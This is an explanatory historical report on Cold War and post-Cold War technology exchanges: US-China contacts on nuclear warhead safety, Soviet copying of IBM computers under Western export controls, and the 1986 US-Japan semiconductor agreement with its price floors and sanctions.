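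The legal argument against helping was weaker for China than for Pakistan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons, but it counts China as a nuclear power because China tested a weapon in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. Washington also found a way round the treaty for France in the 1970s. French scientists described their work on weapon locks, and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track, a practice the Americans called "negative guidance". The treaty therefore made it harder to help China, but a willing government could still have done so.

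Contacts between the two countries' weapons scientists grew over the following decade. In 1988 Yang brought five Chinese weapons scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb. In June 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and the weapons laboratories in Sichuan, in south-western China. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew only two of the five were weapons scientists. The other three had links to American intelligence. Yanliang Pan reports in *The Foreign Service Journal* that what the visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more accurately.

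China asked for PAL technology again in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it thought answering would reveal too much about American warheads. In February 1994 General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in China's weapons programme, visited three American weapons laboratories with several colleagues. They asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, and the Energy Department turned them down. Up to this point the Americans had seen more of China's weapons programme than the Chinese had seen of theirs.

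Hecker went to China in March 1994 because he was worried about its nuclear materials. At a civilian institute in Beijing he found lax or nonexistent safety and security practices. In May he and his colleagues wrote a paper for the Energy Department, in which they judged that China had designed its warheads for reliability and relied on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads did not appear to have one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the chemical explosive goes off by accident at a single point. They also did not seem to use insensitive explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or crash.

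In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics in Mianyang, Sichuan, which designs China's warheads. Their hosts were interested in working together on warhead safety, and Hecker recommended it to the Energy Department as one of four initial subjects. He planned to begin with basic science, as with the Russians.

The hosts also said that China needed a few more nuclear tests to make its weapons safer before a worldwide test ban. That same week, the Academy carried out a test at Lop Nur without telling the visitors. Hecker cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that this test demonstrated principles for smaller warheads, which later let China put several on one missile. A test in July 1996 did demonstrate insensitive explosives. The tests therefore made China's weapons both safer and more capable, which is one reason American officials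 found it hard to treat safety as a separate subject.

### From a narrow programme to the Cox report

The State Department approved contact between the laboratories in July 1994 but limited it to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and keeping track of nuclear material, which excluded warhead safety. Officials from six agencies supervised every exchange, and most worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The Americans lost touch with the weapons scientists they had met in Mianyang. The programme still produced some results, including a week in Beijing in June 1998 when experts from both countries showed Chinese officials how to combine alarms, measurements and record-keeping to protect nuclear material.

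That year the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. Three years earlier a Chinese informant had given the CIA documents showing that China had details of the W88, an advanced warhead for submarine missiles. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. In March 1999 *The New York Times* reported that the theft had taken place at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at the laboratory.

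Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious but notes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

In April 1999, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had acquired classified information on American warheads by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts for nuclear safety. Scholars at Stanford University found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the Cox report. Neither assessment had much effect on Congress, and American agencies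 strongly discouraged contact with the Chinese.

China then broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. The Cox report had hurt Chinese scientists too, because newspapers there repeated its claim that the country's warheads depended on stolen American work. Many readers believed it, including some of the scientists' relatives and friends. When Hecker met Hu Side, the former head of the Academy, in January 2004, Hu wanted to resume cooperation. General Qian would agree only if the Energy Department stated in a letter that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides.

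Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, tried several times to get this letter approved. Officials in the George W. Bush administration would accept the word "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". They were arguing about relative gains, even though the programme had taught China little about weapons and given the Americans access they had never had before. No later administration signed the letter either.

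### Was it trust, politics or fear of safer weapons?

Another possible explanation for the refusals is political risk. Helping an enemy with its nuclear weapons looks bad at home and can make the enemy's arsenal seem legitimate. This alone does not fit the record, since the United States helped the Soviet Union in 1962 but refused China in 1994, when relations were much better. But political risk also depends on how much a government has to share and for how long. McNaughton could give a single speech, while sharing a modern lock would have meant years of visits by foreign weapons scientists, any of which could have become a scandal. Sharing a more complex device therefore also carries more political risk, and Ding's four cases cannot fully separate the two explanations.

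Hecker's history of the China programme gives politics a larger role. By October 1994 the scientists on both sides were willing to discuss warhead safety, but officials in Washington stopped them before they could build the trust that Ding's theory requires. The Cox report then ended the attempt. Hecker is not a neutral witness, as he had promoted the programme and the Cox report damaged his laboratory, but the narrowing of the programme in 1994 is documented. Ding's argument still explains why the politics did so much damage, because China needed the visits, whereas the Soviet Union could use the idea of a lock without meeting an American engineer.

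Another fear was that safer weapons would encourage riskier behaviour. A government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons more widely or keep them ready to fire. Locks allowed the United States itself to resume sending weapons to Europe. But this worry should have applied most strongly to the Soviet Union, the most dangerous rival of the four, and the United States shared the idea with it anyway. China has no American locks, but it has since moved towards a larger force that is readier to launch.

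There are only four cases, and the United States was the donor in all of them. Ding's claim about trust rests on the three cases with complex technology, in which only Russia received substantial help. But Russia also differed from China and Pakistan in that it already knew how to build advanced warheads, its government was friendly in the 1990s, and the Soviet collapse had created an urgent danger. France fits the theory, since American scientists helped it through repeated meetings, but France was an ally. The cases make Ding's explanation plausible, but they can't show that more contact would have persuaded Washington to share locks with China.

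Russia was another source of help for China. The two countries' weapons laboratories began working together in the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020, when the Academy sent medical supplies to Russian laboratory cities during the pandemic. A 1994 paper by Hecker and his colleagues suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, though no evidence has confirmed this. If Russia did, China got its locks through contact between laboratories, as Ding's theory would predict, and the American refusal achieved little.

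### US-China contacts after 1999

Civilian cooperation recovered. In 2005 the two countries held another demonstration of how to protect nuclear material. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped China improve security at eleven facilities that held radioactive material and remove thousands of radiation sources from other sites. A joint training centre for nuclear security opened outside Beijing in 2016. This was a negotiated gain, because China got better protection for its materials and the United States faced a lower risk that terrorists would obtain them.

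It is unclear how much China's weapons sites benefited. Hecker says both that the Americans do not know how much the military laboratories adopted and that he believes cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The military laboratories could learn from China's civilian institutes, so some of the gain probably reached them.

Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005 and kept talking to Chinese weapons scientists outside government channels. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes the Stanford programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on threats such as terrorist attacks. The participants also discussed North Korea's nuclear tests, and both sides told their governments what they learned. The pandemic interrupted the work.

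By then the official relationship was getting worse. In 2018 the United States heavily restricted exports of civilian nuclear technology to China, citing theft and possible military use. According to Pan, the restrictions ended several joint projects, including a plan by Bill Gates's company TerraPower to build its first reactor in China. Hecker now describes military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters as "essentially nonexistent". He regards a recent congressional report on Chinese access to Energy Department research as alarmingly similar to the Cox report.

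The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit group, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Unofficial talks continue. On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI met Chinese experts at the training centre near Beijing and discussed new types of reactor, the use of AI to detect intruders, and rules against attacking civilian nuclear plants. The published account does not mention warhead safety.

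## US-Soviet computing: copying, export controls and limited exchange

American officials shared the idea of a weapon lock because a safer Soviet arsenal also protected Americans. They had no such reason to help with computers. The same computer could run a payroll, help design a warhead or break a code, so any improvement in Soviet computing might strengthen the Soviet military. Soviet officials also had little need to ask for help, because their engineers could get much of what they wanted by reading American manuals, buying American machines or stealing them. The two countries ran some joint computing projects, but these achieved far less than their work on rescue satellites or the space station.

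### Soviet designs of the 1950s

American engineers finished ENIAC, the first large electronic digital computer, in 1946. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) reports that the Soviet Union tried to buy its documentation and later the machine itself. Soviet engineers began work on their own computer, the MESM, in 1948 and had it running in 1951. Britain's EDSAC had become the first practical computer to keep its program in memory along with its data in 1949, but no other country in continental Europe had such a computer when the MESM began running. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to manufacture a computer in series.

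The two countries then put computers to different uses. Soviet engineers wanted them for scientific calculation, and often preferred analog machines, which represent numbers as voltages or currents. The Soviet Union had no counterpart to the American firms that sold cash registers and punchcard machines to offices. Those firms found a much larger market for digital computers in record-keeping than they had forecast. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its successor, the M-220, over about fifteen years.

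Goodman calls it something of a myth that Stalin's hostility to computing caused the Soviet Union's slow start, because the ideological objection was to mathematical methods in economic planning. By the late 1950s Soviet academics were very enthusiastic about cybernetics, the science of controlling complex systems, but the officials who decided on investment ignored them. The Soviet military could have insisted on better machines, and Goodman thinks it deliberately chose not to.

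### Choosing the IBM System/360

In the 1960s, falling growth and a rising number of clerks made Soviet planners take office computing seriously. They needed a family of compatible machines, so that enterprises could move to larger computers without rewriting their programs. The first Soviet attempt, the Ural-10 series, went into production in 1965 but handled records badly, and its factory probably made no more than 1,000 of them. IBM had announced its own compatible family, the System/360, in 1964, and had built more than 35,000 by 1970.

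The official Soviet history dates the decision to follow IBM's computer designs to December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. But Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalls that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the plan about five years earlier. The joint programme was named the Unified System, or ES EVM from its Russian initials, though Western analysts usually called it Ryad ("series").

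The allies disagreed about the design. East Germany was already working on an IBM-compatible machine and pushed for that approach, while others appealed to national pride. Some Soviet scientists wanted to build on a domestic design such as the BESM-6, which until 1973 was at least ten times as fast as any other computer in Soviet series production. But it was slower than the CDC 6600, an American machine of 1963-64, and Soviet factories made only about 150 of them in twelve years.

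### What copying gave and what it cost

Soviet and East European engineers used their own circuits but copied the features of the IBM System/360 that programs depended on, mainly its instructions and data formats. Compatibility gave them access to software on which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years. The United States had no effective way to withhold the software, because IBM had thousands of customers and published much of the documentation.

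Ryad computers varied in their compatibility with IBM software. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) describes an East German model, the ES-1040, that ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and a failed Hungarian attempt to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020. The ES-1020's designers had apparently tried to reuse IBM's microcode, the lowest layer of instructions, which IBM had timed for its own circuits. Engineers then had to write new microcode for each model. The system's commands stayed in English, so some Soviet operators worked with a dictionary beside them. The Ryad computers did give Soviet users access to disk storage and printers with Cyrillic letters, which few had had before.

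The cost was a built-in delay. Engineers who copy a product can only start once it exists, and both Goodman and the CIA report that the Soviet bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The programme was therefore likely to stay at least one development cycle behind. Goodman's and the CIA's dates show the gap widening:

| Development | In the West | In the Soviet Union | Gap |
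|---|---|---|---|
| Practical computer with its program in memory | 1949 | 1951 | 2 years |
| Large transistor computer | 1958 | 1964 | 6 years |
| Integrated circuits in a medium or large computer | 1965 | 1972-73 | 7-8 years |
| System/360 and the first Unified System model | 1964-65 | 1972 | 7-8 years |
| System/370 and its Soviet counterparts | 1970-71 | 1979 | 8-9 years |

The Soviet Union was six years behind before it copied the System/360, so copying did not create the lag, though it made catching up harder. In 1980 the CIA estimated that the gap had been about seven years in the mid-1970s. It predicted that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have computers like Western ones of the early 1970s, a gap of about fifteen years. In 1994 Roald Sagdeev, who had advised the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev on science, also gave a figure of fifteen years for computers and microelectronics.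 Time magazine reported Western estimates of three to ten years in the 1970s, depending on the technology.

### CoCom and the licensing of computers

From January 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement, not based on a treaty. Members kept lists of weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, and any member could block an exception to the embargo. The industrial list shrank from 285 items in 1952 to 149 in 1976.

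An American firm that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Soviet buyer needed an export licence and an exception from CoCom. Officials from five departments reviewed the request, with advice from the CIA, and CoCom's members then had to agree unanimously. The CoCom stage added an average of 40 days in most cases. Computers made up more than half the value of approved exceptions from 1974 to 1977.

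CoCom members rejected only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. These figures understate how strict the controls were, because governments often settled the hardest cases privately or never submitted them.

In March 1974 President Richard Nixon approved new rules for computer exports. The rules, which appear in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), raised the limit on computers that firms could sell through a simplified procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. The buyer had to sign a promise of peaceful use and let the seller's staff into the computer room every month, or every quarter for smaller machines. The staff would report to the licensing authorities. Officials would judge more powerful computers case by case, and the technology for making computers stayed under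 embargo.

Gus Weiss, the White House official who ran the study behind these rules, explains their logic in *The Farewell Dossier*. The Soviet Union was short of foreign currency and would spend what it had on the most powerful computers it could get. Weiss judged that the possible sales were small and the risk from large machines was great.

Control Data, an American manufacturer, tested US export controls when it tried to sell Moscow a $13 million Cyber 76 computer for weather forecasting. The company promised that its own technicians would run the machine, which would raise an alarm if anyone tried to change its task. Defense Department scientists objected that a related model, the Cyber 74, helped the United States read satellite data and break codes. The Carter administration refused the export licence in 1977. Control Data's safeguards resembled an inspection regime, but they could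 not remove the worry that Soviet engineers would study the computer.

US allies did not always follow Washington's export denials. In July 1978 Carter denied the US firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but by then the contract was going to a French firm. Because only the United States had refused, Sperry-Univac lost the sale and the Soviet Union could still get a computer.

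### Afghanistan and the Farewell papers

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In response, Carter cancelled several computer sales and blocked equipment for the Kama River truck plant. CoCom's members also stopped granting exceptions for most sales to the Soviet Union.

In 1981 the West learned how much of its technology the Soviet Union had been taking without a licence. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, had photographed 4,000 secret documents about Line X, the operating arm of a KGB directorate that the Soviet leadership had set up in 1970 to collect Western science and technology. President François Mitterrand of France told President Ronald Reagan about the source that July. The documents listed more than 200 Line X officers and showed that the service had met between two thirds and three quarters of its collection targets.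 They also showed that the West had lost technology in computers, semiconductors, radar and machine tools.

Line X also used the official exchanges of the 1970s. Weiss says that about a third of a 100-member Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and that a visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Senior Soviet computer managers once got visas to visit a watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and chip firm to the trip. The request was legal and left the Defense Department too little time to object.

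In January 1982 Weiss proposed to the CIA's director, William Casey, that American agencies supply Line X with faulty versions of the goods it was seeking. By his account, altered chips reached Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss calls the scheme a great success, but he proposed it himself, and the claim needs confirmation from Soviet records. The arrests and expulsions are easier to believe. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Line X's work in Europe collapsed. The Soviet authorities executed Vetrov in 1983.

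Smuggling continued through firms in allied countries. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* recounts that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with restricted computer controls for machine tools in the early 1980s, and updated the software on site between 1982 and 1984. Of the main evasion cases, only this one drew a strong American response.

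It is less clear how much theft helped Soviet computing. Goodman judged that efforts to collect Western technology, open and secret, had little effect on the industry's overall development before the 1970s, because Soviet factories could not make full use of what they got. The Farewell papers show a far larger effort after 1970, but they do not prove that Soviet engineers could build the technology it sought. The CIA found that technical information, some of it public and some proprietary, had helped the designers of the Unified System more than stolen or purchased machines had.

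### Chess, a working group and an institute near Vienna

The earliest joint effort was a chess match, begun at the end of 1966, between a Stanford University program and one from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the Soviet program won 3-1 after nine months, although it ran on slower hardware. The American program searched only moves it rated plausible, while the Soviet one searched every legal move to a fixed depth. The result gave both sides early evidence for the Soviet method, and neither had to reveal how its computers worked. The Soviet program's successor, Kaissa, ran on a British computer and won the first world computer chess championship in 1974.

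Official cooperation started with the science and technology agreement, signed at the Moscow summit on 24 May 1972 along with the space agreement. Computers in management was one of its six initial subjects. Four American and six Soviet members of the working group met in Washington that October. The Soviet members also visited New York University's Courant Institute, an AT&T research centre, an insurance company and a Control Data service centre. The group chose five topics, including the theory of software and the use of computers to solve large planning problems.

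Progress was slow. One project, on computers in the training of senior managers, was proposed in 1973 but had no complete work programme until 1975. A record in the CIA's files shows that the experts on another project decided they first needed a joint glossary, because they used technical terms differently. In 1975, after only about eighteen months of meetings, Congress's auditors at the GAO reported that the exchange of information under the wider science agreement had been limited and "of little technical benefit to the United States". In *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, Carey reviewed an evaluation of the full ten years and wrote that a few of the agreement's eleven working groups achieved respectable results and several had little to show. The Reagan administration let the agreement lapse in 1982.

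The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis lasted longer. In 1966, President Lyndon Johnson's administration suggested that scientists from East and West work together on problems common to industrial societies. McGeorge Bundy, who had advised Kennedy on the joint Moon offer, negotiated with Dzhermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet science official. Scientific bodies from twelve countries signed the charter in October 1972, and the institute was based at Laxenburg, outside Vienna. Its first director was an American, Howard Raiffa, and Gvishiani chaired its council.

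The institute's staff used computers to model energy, water and pollution, and published the results. In 1981 they completed a study of the world's energy supply over the next fifty years. In the 1980s they built a model of acid rain that European governments later used to negotiate the 1994 protocol on sulphur emissions. The Reagan administration stopped paying for American membership in 1982, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the membership with private money. The institute was a negotiated gain, and it was easier for both superpowers to stay because its work didn't help either of them build better computers.

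### Controls, planning or copying?

Western export controls mattered most for the largest machines. Sagdeev thought the lack of a home-built supercomputer was the clearest sign of Soviet backwardness, and the 1974 rules had closed off the legal route to buying one. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) argues that changes in the controls also changed Soviet technology policy in the 1960s. The controls may have shaped policy, but they don't explain why Soviet factories benefited so little from the technology they could obtain. The Soviet Union also restricted its own specialists' travel and the circulation of foreign technology at home. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* argues that CoCom worked better because the Soviet and Chinese economies were largely isolated by choice.

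A comparison within the Soviet bloc supports this. CoCom's export controls also covered East Germany and Hungary, but Goodman thinks some of the smaller allies had more computing capability per head than the Soviet Union, probably in part because they had more contact with the West. The comparison is imperfect because East Germans may have obtained American technology through West Germany.

Central planning did more damage to Soviet computing than export controls did. A computer factory's most important target might be the number of processors it made, while printers and disk drives counted for less and customer service for very little. At an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan, an ES-1020 computer spent three years in a room without air conditioning and overheated. Staff there used their equipment for three hours a day, against a norm of fifteen. Replacing a faulty part could take a year.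 By the late 1970s the Soviet Union was making more computers than it could maintain, and export controls don't explain why machines stood idle.

Copying alone is a weaker explanation. Japanese firms also adopted the System/360's design, and Goodman calls them the most successful adopters. Unlike Soviet factories, they competed for customers and dealt freely with American companies. The native alternative was not obviously better, as the Ural-10 shows. By copying IBM, the Soviet Union probably lost some original work by its best designers, but they would still have faced the same planners, factories and shortages.

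### Who gained

The Soviet Union gained several thousand usable computers and a large stock of software for much less than it would have cost to develop them from scratch. Most of this gain was spillover, some of it through theft, and Soviet planners wasted part of it. The United States gained little in return. Exports approved as exceptions to CoCom controls totaled $214 million in 1977, and the American share was about $55 million. The United States kept its military lead in computing, but that was a relative gain rather than a shared one.

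The largest American benefit came from defence spending at home. In the 1950s the Air Force paid for SAGE, a computer network that tracked Soviet bombers, and IBM used what it learned on the project to build an airline reservation system. In 1962 integrated circuits cost about $50 each, and the American government bought the entire output, largely for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 it was buying a little over a third, and the average price had fallen below $3. The Pentagon's research agency also paid for ARPANET, which linked its first computers in 1969 and grew into the internet.

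Commercial demand contributed to these advances alongside the rivalry. American businesses' orders for record-keeping machines drove much of the progress in memory and storage. Without the Cold War, the United States would probably still have had a large computer industry, but it might have waited longer for cheap chips and a national network. Soviet factories later made chips that matched Texas Instruments' designs pin for pin, and Soviet programmers connected their own network to the international ones in 1990, a year before the Soviet Union broke up.

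## US-Japan semiconductors: a trade fight between allies

American officials tried to keep advanced computers from the Soviet Union but not from Japan, a military ally since the early 1950s. American firms had licensed their chip technology to Japanese companies for decades. In the 1980s those companies took most of the world market for memory chips, and many in Washington saw the loss as a threat to national power. The United States pressed Japan to accept price floors and a target for foreign sales, then imposed tariffs when it judged that Japan was not complying. It also paid almost half the cost of a research consortium to help American firms catch up.

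### Japan's research project and the memory market

In the mid-1970s Japanese firms made good chips for watches and calculators but trailed in chips for computers. Hart (1987), in *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute*, reports that Japanese officials feared poorer countries might take over consumer electronics while the United States kept the computer business. In March 1976 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and the posts ministry brought the main chip makers, including NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba, into a four-year project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for packing many more transistors onto one chip. The companies ran a joint laboratory, and the government put in about $150 million. Much of the budget went to American manufacturing and testing equipment.

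Scholars disagree about how much the VLSI project mattered. Hart calls it crucial in bringing Japanese firms to the technological frontier. Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong (2025), in *Chips in Japan*, credit it with advances in electron-beam lithography, a way of drawing very fine circuits, but note that companies did not send their best people to joint projects of this kind. The economist Douglas Irwin thinks admirers of the American chip industry have wholly exaggerated MITI's part. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, points instead to the Japanese firms' ties with banks, which helped them through slumps, and to a strong dollar and poor quality control on the American side. Japan also had a large home market, because its consumer electronics makers bought nearly half the chips sold there. The American government also funded chip research, and in 1986 it spent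 about ten times as much as Japan's did, mostly for defence. The VLSI project probably helped Japanese firms catch up in manufacturing, but they had other advantages that would have helped them without it.

Japanese firms did best in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. DRAM chips from different makers were interchangeable, so firms competed on price and reliability. A new generation with four times the capacity arrived about every three years. American firms' share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 per cent in 1978 to 20 per cent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30 per cent to about 75 per cent.

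### The slump of 1985

American shipments of small computers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell by 8 per cent in 1985, and the market for memory chips shrank by 60 per cent. Chip makers in both countries had built too much capacity, and both lost money. Of the American firms that sold chips on the open market, only Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho, kept making DRAMs. Irwin attributes three quarters of the American companies' lost revenue that year to weak demand and the other quarter to lost market share.

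The American firms accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which in trade law means selling abroad below the home price or below cost. Micron filed a case in June 1985, and Intel and two other companies filed one on a different type of memory chip in September. In December the Commerce Department opened a case on newer DRAMs without a company's request. By March 1986 it had set provisional duties of 20 to 109 per cent on those chips.

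In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin (1996) shows that the calculations behind the dumping findings were shaky. Officials estimated what each chip should have cost and added a profit of at least 8 per cent. In the case on an older generation of DRAM, the one Japanese firm that supplied verifiable profit figures had earned more than that minimum, so officials added its profit margin to the other firms' estimated costs. A finding of dumping therefore did not show that a company was selling at a loss.

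The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' lobby, complained in June 1985 that Japan's market was closed. American firms had 83 per cent of sales at home and 55 per cent in Europe in 1984, but 11 per cent in Japan. Japan had removed its formal barriers by 1975, and the association could not name a current government policy that kept its members out. But the large Japanese chip makers were also the large chip buyers, and they traded with each other. Irwin thinks the figures are equally consistent with each country's firms doing best at home. Baldwin (1990), in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, judges that the closure was probably real and significantly harmed foreign producers. The two economists agree much more closely about the price floor that followed.

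### The 1986 agreement and its secret letter

Heavy duties would take effect almost automatically unless the two governments settled by the end of July 1986. Japan offered a minimum price for chips sold in the United States. The American side refused because cheap chips would flow to other countries, undercutting American chip makers there and letting foreign computer makers pay less for chips than American ones. The negotiators reached an agreement shortly before midnight on 30 July, and the two governments signed it on 2 September.

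Under the agreement, the Commerce Department calculated a minimum price each quarter for each Japanese company, based on that company's costs. Japan promised to monitor its export prices to third countries and to encourage Japanese firms to buy foreign chips. A secret letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would hold slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years, up from 8.5 per cent. The Japanese government wrote that it "considers that this can be realized", but added that the outcome would depend partly on the sellers' efforts.

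The American trade office withheld the letter from other US government agencies. Its officials treated the 20 per cent as a commitment, while Japan denied having guaranteed any share. *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, later supported Japan's interpretation. The letter's wording also supports it, though Japan should have expected American officials to rely on a number it put in a secret letter.

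### Why a price floor misfires when costs fall with experience

Chip factories throw away many faulty chips when they start a new product and fewer as their engineers learn. Suppose that unit cost falls by 20 per cent each time a firm doubles its cumulative output, the total it has made so far. In millions of chips, with a cost of $10 at the first million, the cost at output *n* is:

c(n) = 10 × n<sup>−0.32</sup>

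In this example, the cost per chip falls by 20 per cent each time a firm's cumulative output doubles, from $8 at two million chips to $6.40 at four million and $5.12 at eight million. A firm with half its rival's experience therefore pays 25 per cent more per chip (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), and a firm with a quarter of the experience pays 56 per cent more. Some know-how leaks between firms, so real gaps are smaller, but a firm that falls behind early has trouble recovering before the next generation of chips arrives.

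Each chip sold today therefore makes later chips cheaper to produce, so a firm has good reason to price low at the start. A firm that expects to sell eight million chips has an average cost of about $7.55 per chip. If it charges that price throughout, it breaks even, although it sells the first 2.4 million chips below their current cost. A rule that compares price with current cost would count this firm as dumping even if it had no plan to harm its rivals. Baldwin thinks the low Japanese prices were probably not predatory, meaning the sellers were not trying to drive out rivals and then raise prices. The Japanese firms' losses in 1985 fit this view, though a firm with patient bankers might also accept losses to outlast its competitors.

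A floor based on past costs will also be too high when costs are falling. If a firm's cumulative output doubles between the quarter when officials collect its costs and the quarter when they apply the floor, the floor will be 25 per cent above its real cost. The first floors had a similar problem because they used old production data. By late September 1986 the American price of a 256K DRAM, the main type at the time, had almost doubled, though better data brought it down the next quarter. High prices also reduce sales, which slows the learning that would have cut costs. The floor did give American firms still making DRAMs some protection from more experienced rivals, but most American firms had already left the business and had no experience to build on.

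### The sanctions of 1987

MITI now had to raise Japanese companies' export prices without any legal power to set them. It issued production forecasts as guidance and could delay export licences for companies that ignored them. In February 1987 MITI recommended a 10 per cent cut in output. The American association then accused it of creating artificial shortages, although it is hard to see how else a government could push up prices. Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary was reportedly among the least cooperative firms.

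Chips remained cheaper in Asia than in the United States, and smugglers drove them across the Canadian and Mexican borders. About 25,000 fitted in the boot of a car, so a difference of $2 a chip could save a buyer more than $40,000 a trip. In March 1987 the CIA lured one Japanese company's sales agents into selling below the price floor in Hong Kong, and American officials showed the invoices to Japan's negotiators. The foreign share of the Japanese chip market had barely changed from 8.5 per cent.

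On 17 April 1987 President Ronald Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million of Japanese goods, including laptop computers, televisions and power tools. It was the first American retaliation of its kind against Japan since the Second World War. The administration tied $135 million of this to dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on foreign sales in Japan. The tariffs hit the large electronics companies that made the chips, and they began to follow MITI's guidance more closely. The administration lifted the dumping tariffs in June and November 1987 but kept the others until 1991. The European Community had complained that the price floors raised costs for its buyers. In 1988 a panel of the GATT, the world trade agreement, found that Japan's monitoring of prices in third countries broke its rules, and Japan stopped the monitoring.

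### Who gained from the higher prices

Computer sales recovered in 1988, but chip supply did not keep up. The price of a 256K DRAM in the United States rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Irwin attributes most of the jump to demand, but the production cuts MITI had encouraged also held back investment in new capacity. Prices stayed well above the official floors even after MITI relaxed its controls in 1989, which suggests that the Japanese companies had learned to restrain output together.

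Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the agreement's price floor harmed American industrial interests more than Japanese ones. Japanese firms made about 90 per cent of the memory chips on which the floor guaranteed above-normal profits. By one estimate, Japanese companies earned $1.2 billion in 1988 on one-megabit DRAMs alone. The floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese companies that built chips into their products had an advantage over foreign competitors who had to pay the higher price.

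Two American chip makers also did well. DRAMs brought in as much as 60 per cent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years. The other American companies that had left the DRAM business did not return to it. Seven American companies, including Intel and IBM, backed a plan for a joint DRAM factory called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because other large buyers would not commit to buying its chips. The price floor meant that American computer makers paid more for chips, and one rough calculation suggests that for each job kept in DRAMs, another was lost in computer manufacturing.

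South Korean firms gained even though the agreement did not cover them. High prices made it easier for Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai to enter a market in which newcomers start with the highest costs, and by the early 1990s Samsung had become the world's largest DRAM maker. Micron then filed a dumping case against the Koreans, and in January 1993 South Korea offered the United States a deal much like Japan's, with measurable increases in purchases of American chips. Micron objected because it expected high duties, and the US government did not pursue the offer. The provisional duty on Samsung had been 87 per cent, but the final one was 0.74 per cent.

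### Renewal in 1991 and the end in 1996

American computer makers had taken little part in the 1986 talks. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed their own lobby, the Computer Systems Policy Project, to oppose the agreement. The trade office told the computer and chip lobbies to settle the matter between themselves. In October 1990 the chip makers agreed to give up the price floors, and the computer makers accepted the 20 per cent target, which cost them nothing. Japan signed a new five-year agreement on these terms in June 1991, and the United States removed its remaining tariffs. The public text now included the target, but said it was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor".

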